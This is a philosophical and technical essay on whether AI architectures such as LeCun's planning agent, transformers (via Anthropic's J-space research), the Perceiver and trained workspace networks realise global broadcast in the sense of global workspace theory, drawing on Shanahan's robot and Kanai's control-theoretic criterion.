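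This is very close to LeCun's planning mode. Shanahan's predictor corresponds to LeCun's world model, his evaluator to the cost module, and his action selector to the actor. Shanahan writes that this first diagram leaves out a major feature, parallelism, and he adds it. On his account, then, wiring of this kind is not enough for a global workspace.

In the expanded design, the workspace sends its current content to several cortical areas at once. Each area responds with a prediction, the predictions compete, and a mechanism modelled on the basal ganglia selects one. That prediction becomes the new content of the workspace, which sends it out again. Shanahan compares the workspace to "the infrastructure of a communications network", because it carries information between areas instead of storing or processing it. This makes the workspace a good example of fixed connections that carry changing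 content.

He tested the design with nearly 40,000 artificial neurons controlling a simulated robot. The robot faced a green cylinder, with a red one out of view on one side and a blue one out of view on the other. It could turn left or right, and its first impulse was to turn right. Before each run, he used a training script to teach it which views to expect from each turn, and that red was bad and blue was good.

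In one of Shanahan's runs, the image of the green cylinder reached the workspace after seven cycles and went out to three association areas. One area linked it to the red cylinder and another to the blue. The red cylinder's image won and entered the workspace on cycle 8. By cycle 11, the "punish" neurons were active and the robot's tendency to turn right was weakening. The robot then evaluated a left turn, returning the green image to the workspace and starting again. This time the blue cylinder's image entered on cycle 20, the "reward" neurons responded, and the robot turned left on cycle 23. The episode took about 17 seconds on his computer.

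In Shanahan's robot, one area had an association with the blue cylinder on cycle 7, but the association lost the competition and stayed local. On cycle 20 it won, and the rest of the system could use it. The evaluator reads the workspace, so it responded to blue only then. LeCun's planning loop lacks this contrast, because the cost module would have scored both predictions. Shanahan's robot also broadcast the bad outcome before rejecting it, as a kitchen robot would have to do to warn someone about a spill.

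To check whether content was spreading, Shanahan measured the mutual information between the workspace and each of the three areas. It peaked when the whole system was stable. An area went quiet if it had learned no pattern close to the one in the workspace, so the areas did not always take up the same content. The connections stayed in place, but the set of areas sharing the content changed from moment to moment.

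Selection in this system is only partial. Predictions compete with one another, but a new camera image overwrites whatever is in the workspace. Tait and colleagues exclude rules that always favour the latest input, so they would probably not count this overwriting as selection. A kitchen robot built the same way could lose its prediction of a spill whenever something new came into view.

The system is also very small. Its three receiving areas all do the same kind of work, and the training script fixed their associations in advance, so the experiment doesn't show modules combining for a task that nobody foresaw. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think such simple systems are especially vulnerable to the small model objection. Shanahan puts words like "conscious" in quotation marks when he applies them to his robot, and wonders whether the quotation marks would be harder to justify for a humanoid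 robot with 100,000 cortical regions instead of six.

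## The return path from readers to the shared state

In Shanahan's robot, the areas that received the workspace's content also competed to supply its next content. In LeCun's agent, the cost module reads the predicted state and computes a number from it, but has no connection for adding anything to that state. The ordinary meaning of "broadcast" doesn't require a return path, since a radio station broadcasts even if its listeners can't call in. But Baars's workspace seems to need one, because he proposed it to explain how specialised processors work together, and it is hard to see how they could if most of them only received.

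A reader could contribute content of its own, as when the sight of a tipping cup brings back the memory of an earlier spill. It could also send weaker feedback that only supports or opposes the content already in the workspace. Baars required at least this weaker feedback. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain, he held in 1988 that a strong signal can't keep information in the workspace unless the modules that receive the broadcast respond with positive feedback. His reason was that people stop noticing things that don't change, such as the hum of a fridge. The feedback is supposed to show that the content is still informative to the receivers, and without it the content fades from consciousness.

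### One-way modules

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini leave Baars's feedback out of their conditions and argue that a module's connection to the workspace need not run both ways. They imagine a conscious system with two-way connections to all its input modules, then add a module that can only send to the workspace. They doubt that this addition would make the system unconscious, so they consider GWT-3 and the matching condition in VanRullen and Kanai's proposal too strong.

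Their extra module writes without reading, and LeCun's cost module does the opposite, but the same reasoning seems to apply. If the engineer instead added a module that received every broadcast and sent nothing back, perhaps one that counts how often the system thinks about food, the system would surely stay conscious, so not every module that reads has to write.

This conclusion is too weak to settle whether LeCun's agent performs global broadcast. In both versions of the thought experiment, the engineer adds one module and leaves the existing two-way connections alone. This shows that an extra one-way module does no harm, but the two-way connections could still be essential.

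A closer test is to imagine removing connections in a woman's brain so that her visual system can still put content into her workspace, but every other processor can only read it. When a cup tips in front of her, her hand moves and her memory records the event, but no memory, word or plan ever comes to mind. Many people would probably say that she still sees the cup. If they're right, the return path matters for thinking but not for being conscious of something. A follower of Baars could answer that the case is impossible, because the sight of the cup couldn't stay in her workspace without feedback from the processors reading it.

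Intuitions about such a drastic change deserve little weight. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that their method doesn't apply to the foundations of the theory. For example, they have no strong intuition that a conscious system would stay conscious if it lost all its parallel modules.

Their own conditions also require some two-way traffic, because the workspace has to broadcast back to modules whose representations compete to enter it. In their language agent, the belief module supplies beliefs when the agent plans and later receives a record of what the agent did. The module for desires and plans also both sends and receives information. Because no module in their design only reads, the example gives LeCun's agent less support than the count of two readers out of three suggested.

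### Kanai's criterion

*A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* (Kanai, 2026) offers a way to measure influence in both directions. It treats a possible workspace as a part of a network that the rest of the network can drive and that can affect the rest in turn.

1. Choose a candidate S, a set of *k* nodes that may be acting as a workspace. All the other nodes form the remainder, R.
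2. Describe how S changes over time, with zₜ₊₁ = Azₜ + Buₜ and yₜ = Czₜ. Here z is the state of S, u is the activity that R feeds into it, and y is what S sends back to R.
3. Find the states of S that activity in R can produce over a horizon of L steps. The reachability matrix, [B, AB, …, Aᴸ⁻¹B], contains this information.
4. Find the differences between states of S that have some effect on R. The observability matrix, which stacks C, CA, …, CAᴸ⁻¹ on top of one another, contains this information.
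5. Multiply the observability matrix by the reachability matrix to get H. Its singular values, η₁, η₂ and so on, are the strengths of the separate routes that lead from R into S and back out to R.

The multiplication matters because a candidate can receive a lot and send a lot without passing on anything it receives. If the parts that receive aren't connected to the parts that send, H is close to zero. H also leaves out any signal that travels from one part of R to another without going through S.

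Kanai summarises H in a signature of four numbers.

- **Capacity** is the most that S could pass on if the directions in which it receives best were also the ones in which it sends best. It equals Σ√(λᵢ(W_c)·λᵢ(W_o)). W_c is the reachability matrix times its own transpose, W_o is the transpose of the observability matrix times that matrix, and λᵢ is the *i*-th largest eigenvalue.
- **Alignment** is the share of this capacity that S uses. If Q is the sum of the singular values, alignment is Q divided by capacity, and it lies between 0 and 1.
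- **Effective dimensionality** is roughly the number of separate routes, with weak ones counting for less. It equals exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = ηᵢ/Q, and runs from 1, when a single route carries everything, to *k*. The signature divides it by *k*.
- **Breadth** depends on which modules S connects. The analyst divides R into *m* modules and computes the energy, or squared strength, that flows through S from each module to each module. If π is one pair's share of the total, breadth is exp(−Σ π ln π)/*m*². With four modules there are 16 pairs, because a module can also reach itself, and breadth is 1 when all 16 carry equal energy.

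Kanai doesn't say which of the four a system needs for conscious access, and leaves that to experiment.

### The 64-node benchmark

To check the method, Kanai simulated a 64-node network in which the right answer was known. Forty-eight nodes formed four specialist modules of 12 each. Another four were the planted mediator, which exchanged varied signals with the specialists. The remaining 12 were decoys: a dense hub whose connections all carried nearly the same signal, four nodes that mostly sent and four that mostly received. A further decoy, the split set, combined two of the senders with two of the receivers. The horizon was 10 steps.

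| Candidate | Capacity | Alignment | Effective dimensionality (out of 4) | Breadth | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted mediator | 3.699 | 0.978 | 3.839 | 0.934 | 3.242 |
| Dense hub | 2.882 | 1.000 | 1.002 | 0.926 | 0.668 |
| Senders | 0.146 | 0.899 | 3.399 | 0.701 | 0.078 |
| Receivers | 0.112 | 0.965 | 3.477 | 0.860 | 0.080 |
| Split set | 2.775 | 0.145 | 2.961 | 0.825 | 0.245 |

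The combined score is the product of the four numbers in the signature. The hub did well on everything except dimensionality, because all its connections amounted to one route. The split set had nearly as much capacity as the hub but used only 14.5% of it, because it received in directions almost at right angles to those in which it sent. A cruder measure, which added up access in both directions without requiring a route inside the candidate, gave the split set a higher score than the real mediator (4.107 to 3.074). The split set's combined score rose as Kanai gradually added the missing connection from the receivers to the senders.

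The planted mediator ranked first among all 635,376 possible sets of four nodes. It also ranked first on betweenness, a standard measure of how many shortest paths run through a node, but only 36th on total connection strength. A faster search found exactly the right four nodes in 45 of 50 other networks of the same type.

Of the candidates in this test, the senders come closest to one-to-many delivery. They reached the specialist modules fairly broadly but got the lowest combined score, capacity. Capacity multiplies receiving by sending, so a pure sender must score low, and the result can't count as evidence that broadcast needs a return path. The benchmark shows that the method finds two-way mediators in networks built to contain them. Kanai likewise claims numerical but not biological validity for the method.

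The receivers' pattern might interest people who think that felt experience can occur without access. Kanai suggests that, from outside, such an experience could look like a state that other systems can produce but that has little effect on them in return. Showing that the state is felt would require some other theory.

The method also doesn't describe how contents compete for selection, why one suppresses another or why people have access to them one at a time. The analyst has to choose the candidate's size and boundary, the length of a time step and the division into modules, and these choices can change the result. In brain recordings from four macaques, deep anaesthesia more than doubled capacity while lowering alignment by about 9%, so the combined score went up. Kanai warns against treating the score as an index of consciousness.

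A two-way connection may also exist without carrying anything. In another of Kanai's simulations, a hidden context variable opened and closed the route between the receiving and sending states of S. Capacity was substantial even when the route was closed, but almost nothing passed through until it opened.

### A worked example

Kanai doesn't apply the criterion to LeCun's agent. The calculation below uses an invented example, a simple kitchen robot with four modules: perception, actor, cost and memory. The candidate S is the predicted state, which has two coordinates. Perception writes the first, how full the cup is, and the actor writes the second, how fast the arm will move. The cost module reads their sum, because a fuller cup and a faster arm both make a spill more likely, and the memory module reads both coordinates. Every connection has a weight of 1, and the horizon is 1.

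The part of H that isn't zero has three rows and two columns.

| | From perception | From actor |
|---|---|---|
| To cost | 1 | 1 |
| To memory, first coordinate | 1 | 0 |
| To memory, second coordinate | 0 | 1 |

Perception and the actor each reach both the cost module and the memory with an energy of 1. Four of the 16 possible pairs therefore carry equal energy, and breadth is 4/16, or 0.25. The singular values are √3 and 1. Their shares are about 0.63 and 0.37, so the effective dimensionality is about 1.93 out of 2. Alignment is 1.

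So this robot comes close to the maximum on alignment and dimensionality even though none of its modules both reads and writes. Kanai writes that a true mediator differs from a feedforward relay, in which content only moves onwards, because the same remainder appears on both sides of the map from R to S to R. But the remainder can be the same on both sides even when some of its modules only write and others only read. Breadth is the only part of the signature that reflects this division.

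If *w* modules only write and *r* others only read, at most *w* × *r* pairs can carry energy, and *w* × *r* is never more than a quarter of *m*². The breadth of a pure relay therefore can't exceed 0.25, which is the robot's score. A higher breadth means that at least one module both reads and writes. The routes that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini list for their language agent connect five of nine possible pairs, which would give a breadth of 0.56 if the five carried equal energy.

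Some of the optional connections in LeCun's design would lift the robot above the limit.

| Version of the robot | Breadth | Effective dimensionality (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.25 | 1.93 |
| The gradient counts as an output to the actor | 0.375 | 1.86 |
| A trained policy in the actor reads both coordinates | 0.375 | 1.97 |
| The memory also writes the first coordinate | 0.375 | 1.90 |
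| Both the trained policy and the memory's writing | 0.5625 | 1.94 |

For the second row, suppose the cost is half the square of the sum. Its gradient with respect to arm speed is the sum, so the gradient works like an output of weight 1 from the state to the actor. Six pairs now carry equal energy, so the breadth is 6/16, or 0.375. The trained policy has the same breadth, although it could tell a full cup moving slowly from a half-empty one moving fast, which an actor that receives only the sum couldn't do. Effective dimensionality differs only slightly between the two cases.

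These numbers also depend on how the designer divides the robot into modules. If the designer combined perception and memory into one module, breadth in the first version would rise from 0.25 to 4/9, or 0.44. That module would both write and read, so the diagram would show a return path even though the robot hadn't changed. Kanai recommends fixing the division into modules before comparing states and, where breadth matters, trying a few plausible alternatives.

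A tiny system can easily achieve high breadth. In the tiny network that Albantakis discusses, breadth would be 1 if both peripheral neurons wrote to the workspace and read from it equally. Requiring return paths therefore does little to answer the small model objection.

### Gradients as feedback

Whether the gradient belongs in the calculation is debatable. LeCun assumes that every module is differentiable, so a module that feeds into another can get an estimate of how the cost changes with its own output. In Meta AI's account, he says this gradient can travel back through the other modules "for planning, reasoning, or learning". A defender could therefore argue that every connection leading to the cost module has a return path.

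The gradients used for learning are the easiest to exclude. *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025) compares a widely shared outline of the mind's architecture with recurrent processing theory, which explains consciousness by feedback signals. One of the memories in that outline processes information forwards when the system performs a task and backwards when it learns. The backward processing doesn't count as feedback in the theory's sense, because it doesn't directly interact with performance. The same reasoning excludes the gradients that train LeCun's critic. But it doesn't exclude a planning gradient, which changes what the agent does and flows while the agent is deciding.

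A planning gradient doesn't write to the predicted state. The actor uses it to adjust its actions, and the predicted state changes only when the world model runs again with the new actions. This forms a loop from the cost module to the actor, the world model and the next predicted state. If a robot's world model predicts a spill, the actor slows the arm and the next prediction shows the cup upright. But the cost module can only push the prediction towards a lower cost. It can't add information for the other modules to use, such as the fact that last week's spill ruined a rug.

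That makes the gradient more like Baars's feedback than like a contribution of content. But Baars's receivers help keep informative content in the workspace, whereas the gradient tends to remove a prediction of a spill and leave a dull prediction of an upright cup unchanged, because it is largest where a small change would lower the cost most.

The gradient is also hard to classify in Kanai's own terms. If it is a message from the cost module to the actor, it goes from one part of R to another, so H excludes it and breadth stays at 0.25. Breadth rises to 0.375 only if the gradient counts as the actor's reading of the state. That description is defensible because backpropagation does run through the world model, but the first seems more natural because the actor gets nothing until the cost module has evaluated the state.

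Whether the gradient path exists also depends on the planning method. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) describes both the cross-entropy method, which uses no gradient, and a gradient-based planner that takes 50 optimisation steps through the model's predictions each time it plans. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) favours the cross-entropy method because gradients through a learned model are noisy and sensitive to the model's errors, while *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) tries to make gradients work better without changing how the model is trained. In *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM* (2026), the planner uses gradients to refine only a few of the best sequences in each round, so the path would exist for only some of the plans considered at the same time.

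Global workspace theory is about how a system processes information, and the planning method is part of that, so changing the method could conceivably give a robot a return path. But the cross-entropy method already lets costs influence the world model, as gradient-based planning does. The costs from one round determine where the search looks in the next, and so which states the world model predicts. A gradient gives the actor more information, with a number for every action instead of one for the whole plan, but under neither method does the cost module put its own content into the shared state.

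### Replies from memory

The short-term memory is a better candidate for a return path, because in LeCun's design the world model can query it and use the values it returns. Suppose a kettle hides the cup from the robot's camera. The memory can supply the coffee level from a few seconds earlier, which becomes part of the next predicted state, and the cost module reads that state. Dawid and LeCun write that the world model can also use the stored pairs of states and costs when it predicts. The cost module's past evaluations might therefore reach later predictions too, although it isn't clear what the world model would do with them.

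However, the memory returns content only when queried, so it can't supply last week's spill on the same stretch of counter unless the world model sends a matching query. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026), by contrast, four modules write competing messages in every round, and all four read the resulting mixture in the next round.

The version of LeCun's agent that comes closest to global broadcast would combine memory replies with a trained policy that reads predicted states. Its memory and actor would then both read the shared state and write to it. This might satisfy Tait and colleagues' requirement that several parts do both, if two parts count as several. The agent would still fail GWT-3, because no connection in the design carries the prediction back to perception.

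## Shared states that every component can read

If LeCun's predicted state fell short of global broadcast only because too few modules read it, an engineer could fix that by connecting every module to it. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, work roughly like this, because every layer can read one shared vector. They are therefore a good test of whether a state that every component can read is enough for broadcast. The Perceiver, a related network, allows the same test with a much smaller shared state.

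### The residual stream

A transformer keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each token of its text. At the first layer, this vector encodes little more than the token itself. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward block, which processes the information at one token. Every block reads the vector x and adds its own result, so x becomes x + f(x). After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the vector into a score for each token that could come next.

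Whatever one block adds therefore reaches every later block, unless something in between cancels it out. The later blocks need no special connection to receive it, and they all receive the same content.

In 2023, Butlin and colleagues considered whether this makes the residual stream a global workspace. One can treat the attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention block, as modules. The stream has fewer dimensions than the layers that read from and write to it, which looks like limited capacity. Later heads can use its content at any position in the text, which looks like broadcast. What the heads add to the stream also depends on what it already contains.

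They found this case relatively weak. The stream has as many dimensions as the system's input, so it may not be a bottleneck. Their main objection is that information only moves forwards. A head in layer 10 can influence layer 11, but for the same token it never receives anything that layer 11 adds. If each module belongs to one layer, no module can broadcast to all the others, but if a module can extend over many layers, nothing distinguishes the modules from the stream.

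Part of this objection doesn't apply to LeCun's agent, because the agent's predicted state is clearly distinct from the cost module that reads it. But Butlin and colleagues judged the stream as a whole, and later work suggests that its parts behave very differently from one another.

### Reading words inside the stream

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used their tool, the Jacobian lens, to search the residual stream for content that a model could put into words. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and did most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

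1. Choose a layer ℓ and calculate how a small change to the stream there would change the final layer's vector, at the same token and at later ones.
2. Average the result over a thousand passages of text. This gives a matrix, J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], where t′ is the same position as t or a later one.
3. Multiply by W_U, the matrix that turns final vectors into token scores. Each row of W_U·J_ℓ is a direction in the stream that belongs to one token.
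4. To read a state h, compute W_U·norm(J_ℓ·h), where norm rescales the vector, and rank the tokens by score.

A state with a large component along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later. The averaging removes directions that lead to the word only in one context. When the researchers asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer.

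Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of states formed by adding together a few of these directions with positive weights. They usually allow up to 25 directions. This limit is essential because there are more directions than dimensions, so without it the combinations could produce almost any state. The J-space's directions run through the same vector as everything else, so it isn't a separate compartment.

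In the middle layers, about 25 of the directions are active at a time, and they account for less than 10% of the variance in a layer. The number of separate ideas active at once is smaller. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of them at once across all the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. When the model read a list of animals, the lens soon showed almost the whole list, including animals the model had not yet read. When the topic changed from animals to colours, the animals disappeared from the lens within a few words.

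### Information that is used without being shared

To test what the J-space does, Gurnee and colleagues measured how far a state extended along two directions, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the state unchanged. In one experiment, they gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the amounts along the "Spanish" and "French" directions.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the exchange |
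|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway, with a French sentence inserted | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the reports and inferences followed the exchange on almost every trial, but the exchange had little effect on the last two tasks. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in every task, so the J-space can contain something that the current task doesn't use.

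In another experiment, the model used information that did not appear in the J-space. Language models track how many characters are in a line so they can break it in the right place. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of regular length, the lens showed no numbers, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the lens showed numbers, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. It also changed the answer from F to S when they asked for the first letter of the number.

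In a more direct comparison, they split the model's representation of a concept into its J-space part, which contained only 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. They then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping the J-space parts of two concepts put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainders, scaled to the same strength, did so in 5%. This effect disappeared when the researchers stopped the remainder from changing the J-space in later layers.

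For 90 questions that needed an unstated intermediate step, the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of trials, and the remainder changed it in 28%. With the relevant J-space content held fixed, the remainder changed the answer in 6% of trials.

Removing the ten most active J-space directions at each token also affected some tasks much more than others. Performance on multi-step questions fell to near zero under the heaviest version of this removal, and summaries and translations became worse than those of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The model answered multiple-choice questions, judged sentiment and found answers in a text almost as well as before. Its performance on arithmetic problems fell less when it could write out its steps, presumably because it could then read intermediate results from its own text instead of keeping them in the J-space.

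### Which circuits read and write

Global workspace theory also predicts that shared content has unusually wide connections. In the middle layers, feedforward blocks amplify J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, while the outputs of single neurons get almost no extra amplification. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the research, says about a hundred times as many components read and write J-space patterns as ordinary ones in some parts of the network. Reading is most concentrated early in the middle layers, and writing is most concentrated late in them.

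A small group of attention heads also carries J-space content from one token to another. Gurnee and colleagues identified the top 1% of heads for carrying this content and switched them off. When they added a concept to the model's internal state and asked what it was, the model named the concept in 54% of trials with these heads on and 9% with them off. Switching them off changed the most likely next word at only 5% of positions in ordinary text, compared with 2% for random heads.

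Some of the amplification may come from how the lens picks its directions. A direction can have a large average effect on later output because later layers amplify it, so strong amplification is partly expected. This is less of a concern for the experiment with attention heads, because switching the heads off had a large effect on one ability and a small effect on ordinary prediction.

One representation could also serve several purposes, though not reliably. Exchanging "France" for "China" gave the right new capital, language and continent. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange produced the intended answer 76 times at normal strength and 101 times at double strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of the 48 trials with countries and in none with numbers. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space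 or represents them inside it along directions that the lens misses.

### From readability to broadcast

Every later layer receives the whole residual stream, including the line lengths and the roughly 93% of a concept's representation that lies outside the J-space. Yet only a small part of that content has most of the functions that workspace theorists expect of broadcast content, such as supporting reports and many different inferences. If the J-space acts as a workspace, then being readable by every component is not enough for a state to be broadcast.

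This conclusion depends on what "readable" means. A block receives every number in the stream, but its learned weights make it respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. All later blocks receive the line length, for example, but perhaps only a few can use it. A defender of readability could count content as readable only if the readers can use it, and the J-space would then fit their view quite well. But this is a much stronger requirement than being connected to the same vector.

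When a question required a line length, some part of the network converted it into a form that could support an answer. Before the question, the length was available in the weak sense that the model could retrieve it if needed. A prediction in LeCun's short-term memory is similar, since another module could use it only after a query had retrieved it.

The lens might also miss a second workspace, because it starts from what the model might say and can only find content with a single-token name. Content without such a name could be widely shared outside the J-space. The shared part of the stream would then be larger than Gurnee and colleagues found, but it probably wouldn't include everything, since some of the stream's features do jobs as narrow as marking the first digit of a page range in a citation.

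### Applying this to a world model

The same distinction applies to a predicted state. Suppose the kitchen robot's state contains the cup's lean, the cup's colour and the distance to the sink. The cost module uses only the lean, while a trained policy uses the lean and the distance. Both modules receive all three numbers, but only the lean affects what both do. Connecting ten more modules to this state would not make its contents more widely shared if each learned to respond to a different number.

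So the number of modules connected to a world model's state is poor evidence that it broadcasts its contents. Some world models might still do so. A small state could consist entirely of numbers that every module that reads it uses. Training might also produce something like the J-space in a world model, though little in LeCun's planning loop would encourage this. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the J-space is useful when an intermediate result has to reach different circuits depending on the context, but in the planning loop every prediction goes to the same cost module.

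Looking for such a part with the Jacobian lens would be difficult, because the lens needs many different outputs. A language model has one for every token in its vocabulary, but the planner for V-JEPA 2 computes only one, a cost equal to the distance between the predicted map and the goal. Raising a number in the map increases the cost if that number is already above its goal value and lowers the cost otherwise. Averaged over many goals, these effects would largely cancel, so the lens might find almost nothing even though every number affects the cost. DreamerV3 would be a better subject, because five networks with different outputs read its state.

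### Dehaene and Naccache's reservations

Dehaene and Naccache, outside experts whom Anthropic invited to comment on the research, concluded that the J-space meets their criterion of global availability (C1) and shows early signs of self-monitoring (C2). For example, when the model is told to suppress a thought and fails, words like "damn" appear in the J-space.

Dehaene and Naccache suggested a test that separates deliberate control from automatic responses. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model sentences that implied a concept. For example, one described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and the model had to name either the country or a different one. Removing "France" from the early part of the J-space barely affected the first task, but made the model fail the second about five times as often. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to the prefrontal cortex's role in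 holding back a habitual response.

In their first draft, they objected that Gurnee and colleagues hadn't shown ignition, and the researchers responded with further analyses. The researchers replaced a country's name with a mixture of two countries' names, (1 − α)·e_B + α·e_A, where e_A and e_B are the names' input vectors, and varied α from 0 to 1. In early layers, the state changed gradually with the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the network, it jumped from one country to the other at a threshold. Individual trials with an even mixture mostly settled on one country instead of staying in between.

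Dehaene and Naccache treat this jump as a sign of all-or-none entry, but the experiment gives only limited support for that reading. The part of the state outside the J-space made the same kind of jump, only slightly later and less sharply, so the jump isn't specific to entry into the J-space. The experiment also tested which of two strong contents prevailed, not whether a faint one entered at all. Dehaene and Naccache had proposed testing whether faint contents enter by using images of gradually increasing contrast.

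The evidence for competition is also mixed. While the model copied a sentence, it could represent two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, and they appeared at the same token about as often as expected by chance. A concept and the answer to a sum appeared together in only 9% of cases, against 29% expected by chance. Adding the concept also reduced how often the answer appeared anywhere in the response, from 95% to 72%. Dehaene and Naccache accept that capacity is limited but think it is unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

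They also list other differences from people, including the lack of dedicated workspace neurons, a body, a lasting episodic memory and probably any sense of a continuous self. Recurrence is the difference most relevant to broadcast. Activity in the human workspace can sustain itself through loops, but a transformer passes each token through its layers only once. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that successive layers could partly substitute for successive moments in the brain, and that generating words creates a loop because the model reads back what it writes. Gurnee and colleagues add that a network without loops can reproduce a recurrent computation for as many steps as it has layers.

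This is a good reply to someone who thinks consciousness needs several stages of processing. It doesn't fully answer Butlin and colleagues, who wanted modules to receive information back from the workspace they write to. Generated words return to the first layer, but they carry far less information than the internal vector. Attention also gives later tokens access to internal representations of earlier ones, though no layer can use it to read from the layers above.

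### Criticism and replication

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that the researchers dropped most requirements for a global workspace and kept only those that naturally accompany the ability to report. He also points out that an older method, the logit lens, already finds much of the same structure by applying the final token-scoring matrix directly to earlier layers. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this overlap, but they found the Jacobian lens more reliable in the earlier middle layers.

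Hoel's first criticism has some merit. The lens identifies directions that affect a model's output, so it's no surprise that changing them changes the model's reports. It is more surprising that the same directions carry unstated reasoning steps and that removing them leaves so many other abilities intact. Because those results could have come out differently, the claim is hard to dismiss as trivial. But they don't show that the model has separate modules, which global workspace theory also requires, and Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found any.

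He also objects to the division of the network into early "sensory" layers, a middle workspace and late "motor" layers. Gurnee and colleagues concede that they drew the later boundary somewhat after the fact. Hoel reports that Anthropic's own code shows no clear three-part structure in some open-weight models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whom Anthropic invited to try to replicate the work on such a model, got more favourable results.

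*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small part of the work using Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. When the model processed the start of a sentence about the animal that spins webs, the Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This result suggests that the Jacobian lens can find unstated concepts in models other than Claude, but it comes from one prompt and no concepts were exchanged or removed, so it doesn't test whether Gemma has a workspace.

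### The Perceiver

The Perceiver has a shared state that is much narrower than its input. The 2021 paper *Perceiver* introduced the architecture to handle hundreds of thousands of inputs by repeatedly distilling them into a small set of internal vectors. Cross-attention uses queries from these vectors to bring in information from the inputs that match. Self-attention then lets the vectors exchange information. A later version, Perceiver IO, also uses cross-attention to produce outputs.

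Juliani, Kanai and Sasai (2022), in *The Perceiver Architecture is a Functional Global Workspace*, argue that this design has four properties of a workspace. It can work with a changing set of modules, attend selectively to them, maintain information and manipulate it. To test this, they compared the full design with versions that lacked cross-attention, self-attention or both. The networks received images divided into four quadrants, each treated as a separate visual module, and produced answers through a motor module.

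The table gives their accuracy on five of the seven tasks. In the last task, the network received an instruction such as "SUM", then markers showing which quadrants to use, then digits, and had to apply the instruction to the digits in those quadrants.

| Task | Full Perceiver | No self-attention | No cross-attention | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the digit | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
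| Name it after it moves to a new quadrant | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Name it despite a distracting digit | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Name the digit from two steps before | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Apply an instruction to marked digits | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Cross-attention clearly helps when information arrives from an unexpected place, but the evidence that self-attention helps is much less clear. Juliani and colleagues write that only the full Perceiver beat chance on the last task, but in their table the version without self-attention has the same score. Unless that score is a mistake, the task doesn't support their claim that a workspace needs both mechanisms.

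None of the tasks tests broadcast very directly, either. Moving a digit tests whether the shared state can take information from a new source. All the answers come from one motor module, so a high score doesn't show that several modules can use the same content. The networks also used the state to reconstruct the image, but Juliani and colleagues don't test whether the reconstruction affects processing in the visual modules.

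Butlin and colleagues reject the Perceiver mainly because it lacks global broadcast. They accept that it arguably has specialised modules, a bottleneck and attention that depends on its current state. But in Perceiver IO, a query specifies which kind of output to produce, so only one output module acts on the shared state in a given trial. The input modules generally receive nothing back. The number of cross-attention layers also limits how many inputs it can take in sequence before starting afresh. Kanai co-wrote both papers, so the two sides of the disagreement overlap.

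By this standard, LeCun's agent does slightly better than Perceiver IO on breadth, because its cost module and memory can both use the same prediction during one planning episode. It does worse on selection, because its world model sends every prediction to the cost module, whereas Perceiver IO's inputs compete for attention in a small shared state.

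## Experiments on trained workspaces

A wiring diagram shows which modules receive a message, but neither the diagram nor switching off the connection shows what they do with it. A network might stop answering questions when its shared channel is closed because its answering module had been combining messages with information it had stored, or because that module had been repeating answers worked out by another module.

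*Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, by Diaoxuan He and Linqian Wu, describes an experiment that separates these possibilities. They ran it on networks with a shared workspace and on networks whose modules message each other directly, so it is the closest existing comparison to the one LeCun's agent raises.

### One message, three possible answers

The main network is a language model with 6.9 million parameters and four modules. One module reads only records of who holds which object, another reads only records of where each person is, and the other two have no records. In each of four rounds, the modules' messages compete for weight in a mixture that all four modules then receive. The part of the network that produces words has no access to this mixture, so a message can affect the answer only through the module responsible for answering.

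If someone asks where the football is, neither record-reading module can answer alone. The test has three steps.

1. Run the network on the Jeff records. In these, Jeff has the football, his location is the room and Bill's is the hospital.
2. Run it on the Bill records, in which Bill holds the football and is in the kitchen. Save the message from the module that knows who holds what.
3. Run the Jeff records again, but replace that module's message with the saved one.

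A module that doesn't use the message will still output "room", and one that relays an answer contained in the message will output "kitchen". If the module takes Bill's name from the message and looks him up in its own records, it will output "hospital", which was not the right answer in either run. This last case is what He and Wu call recombination.

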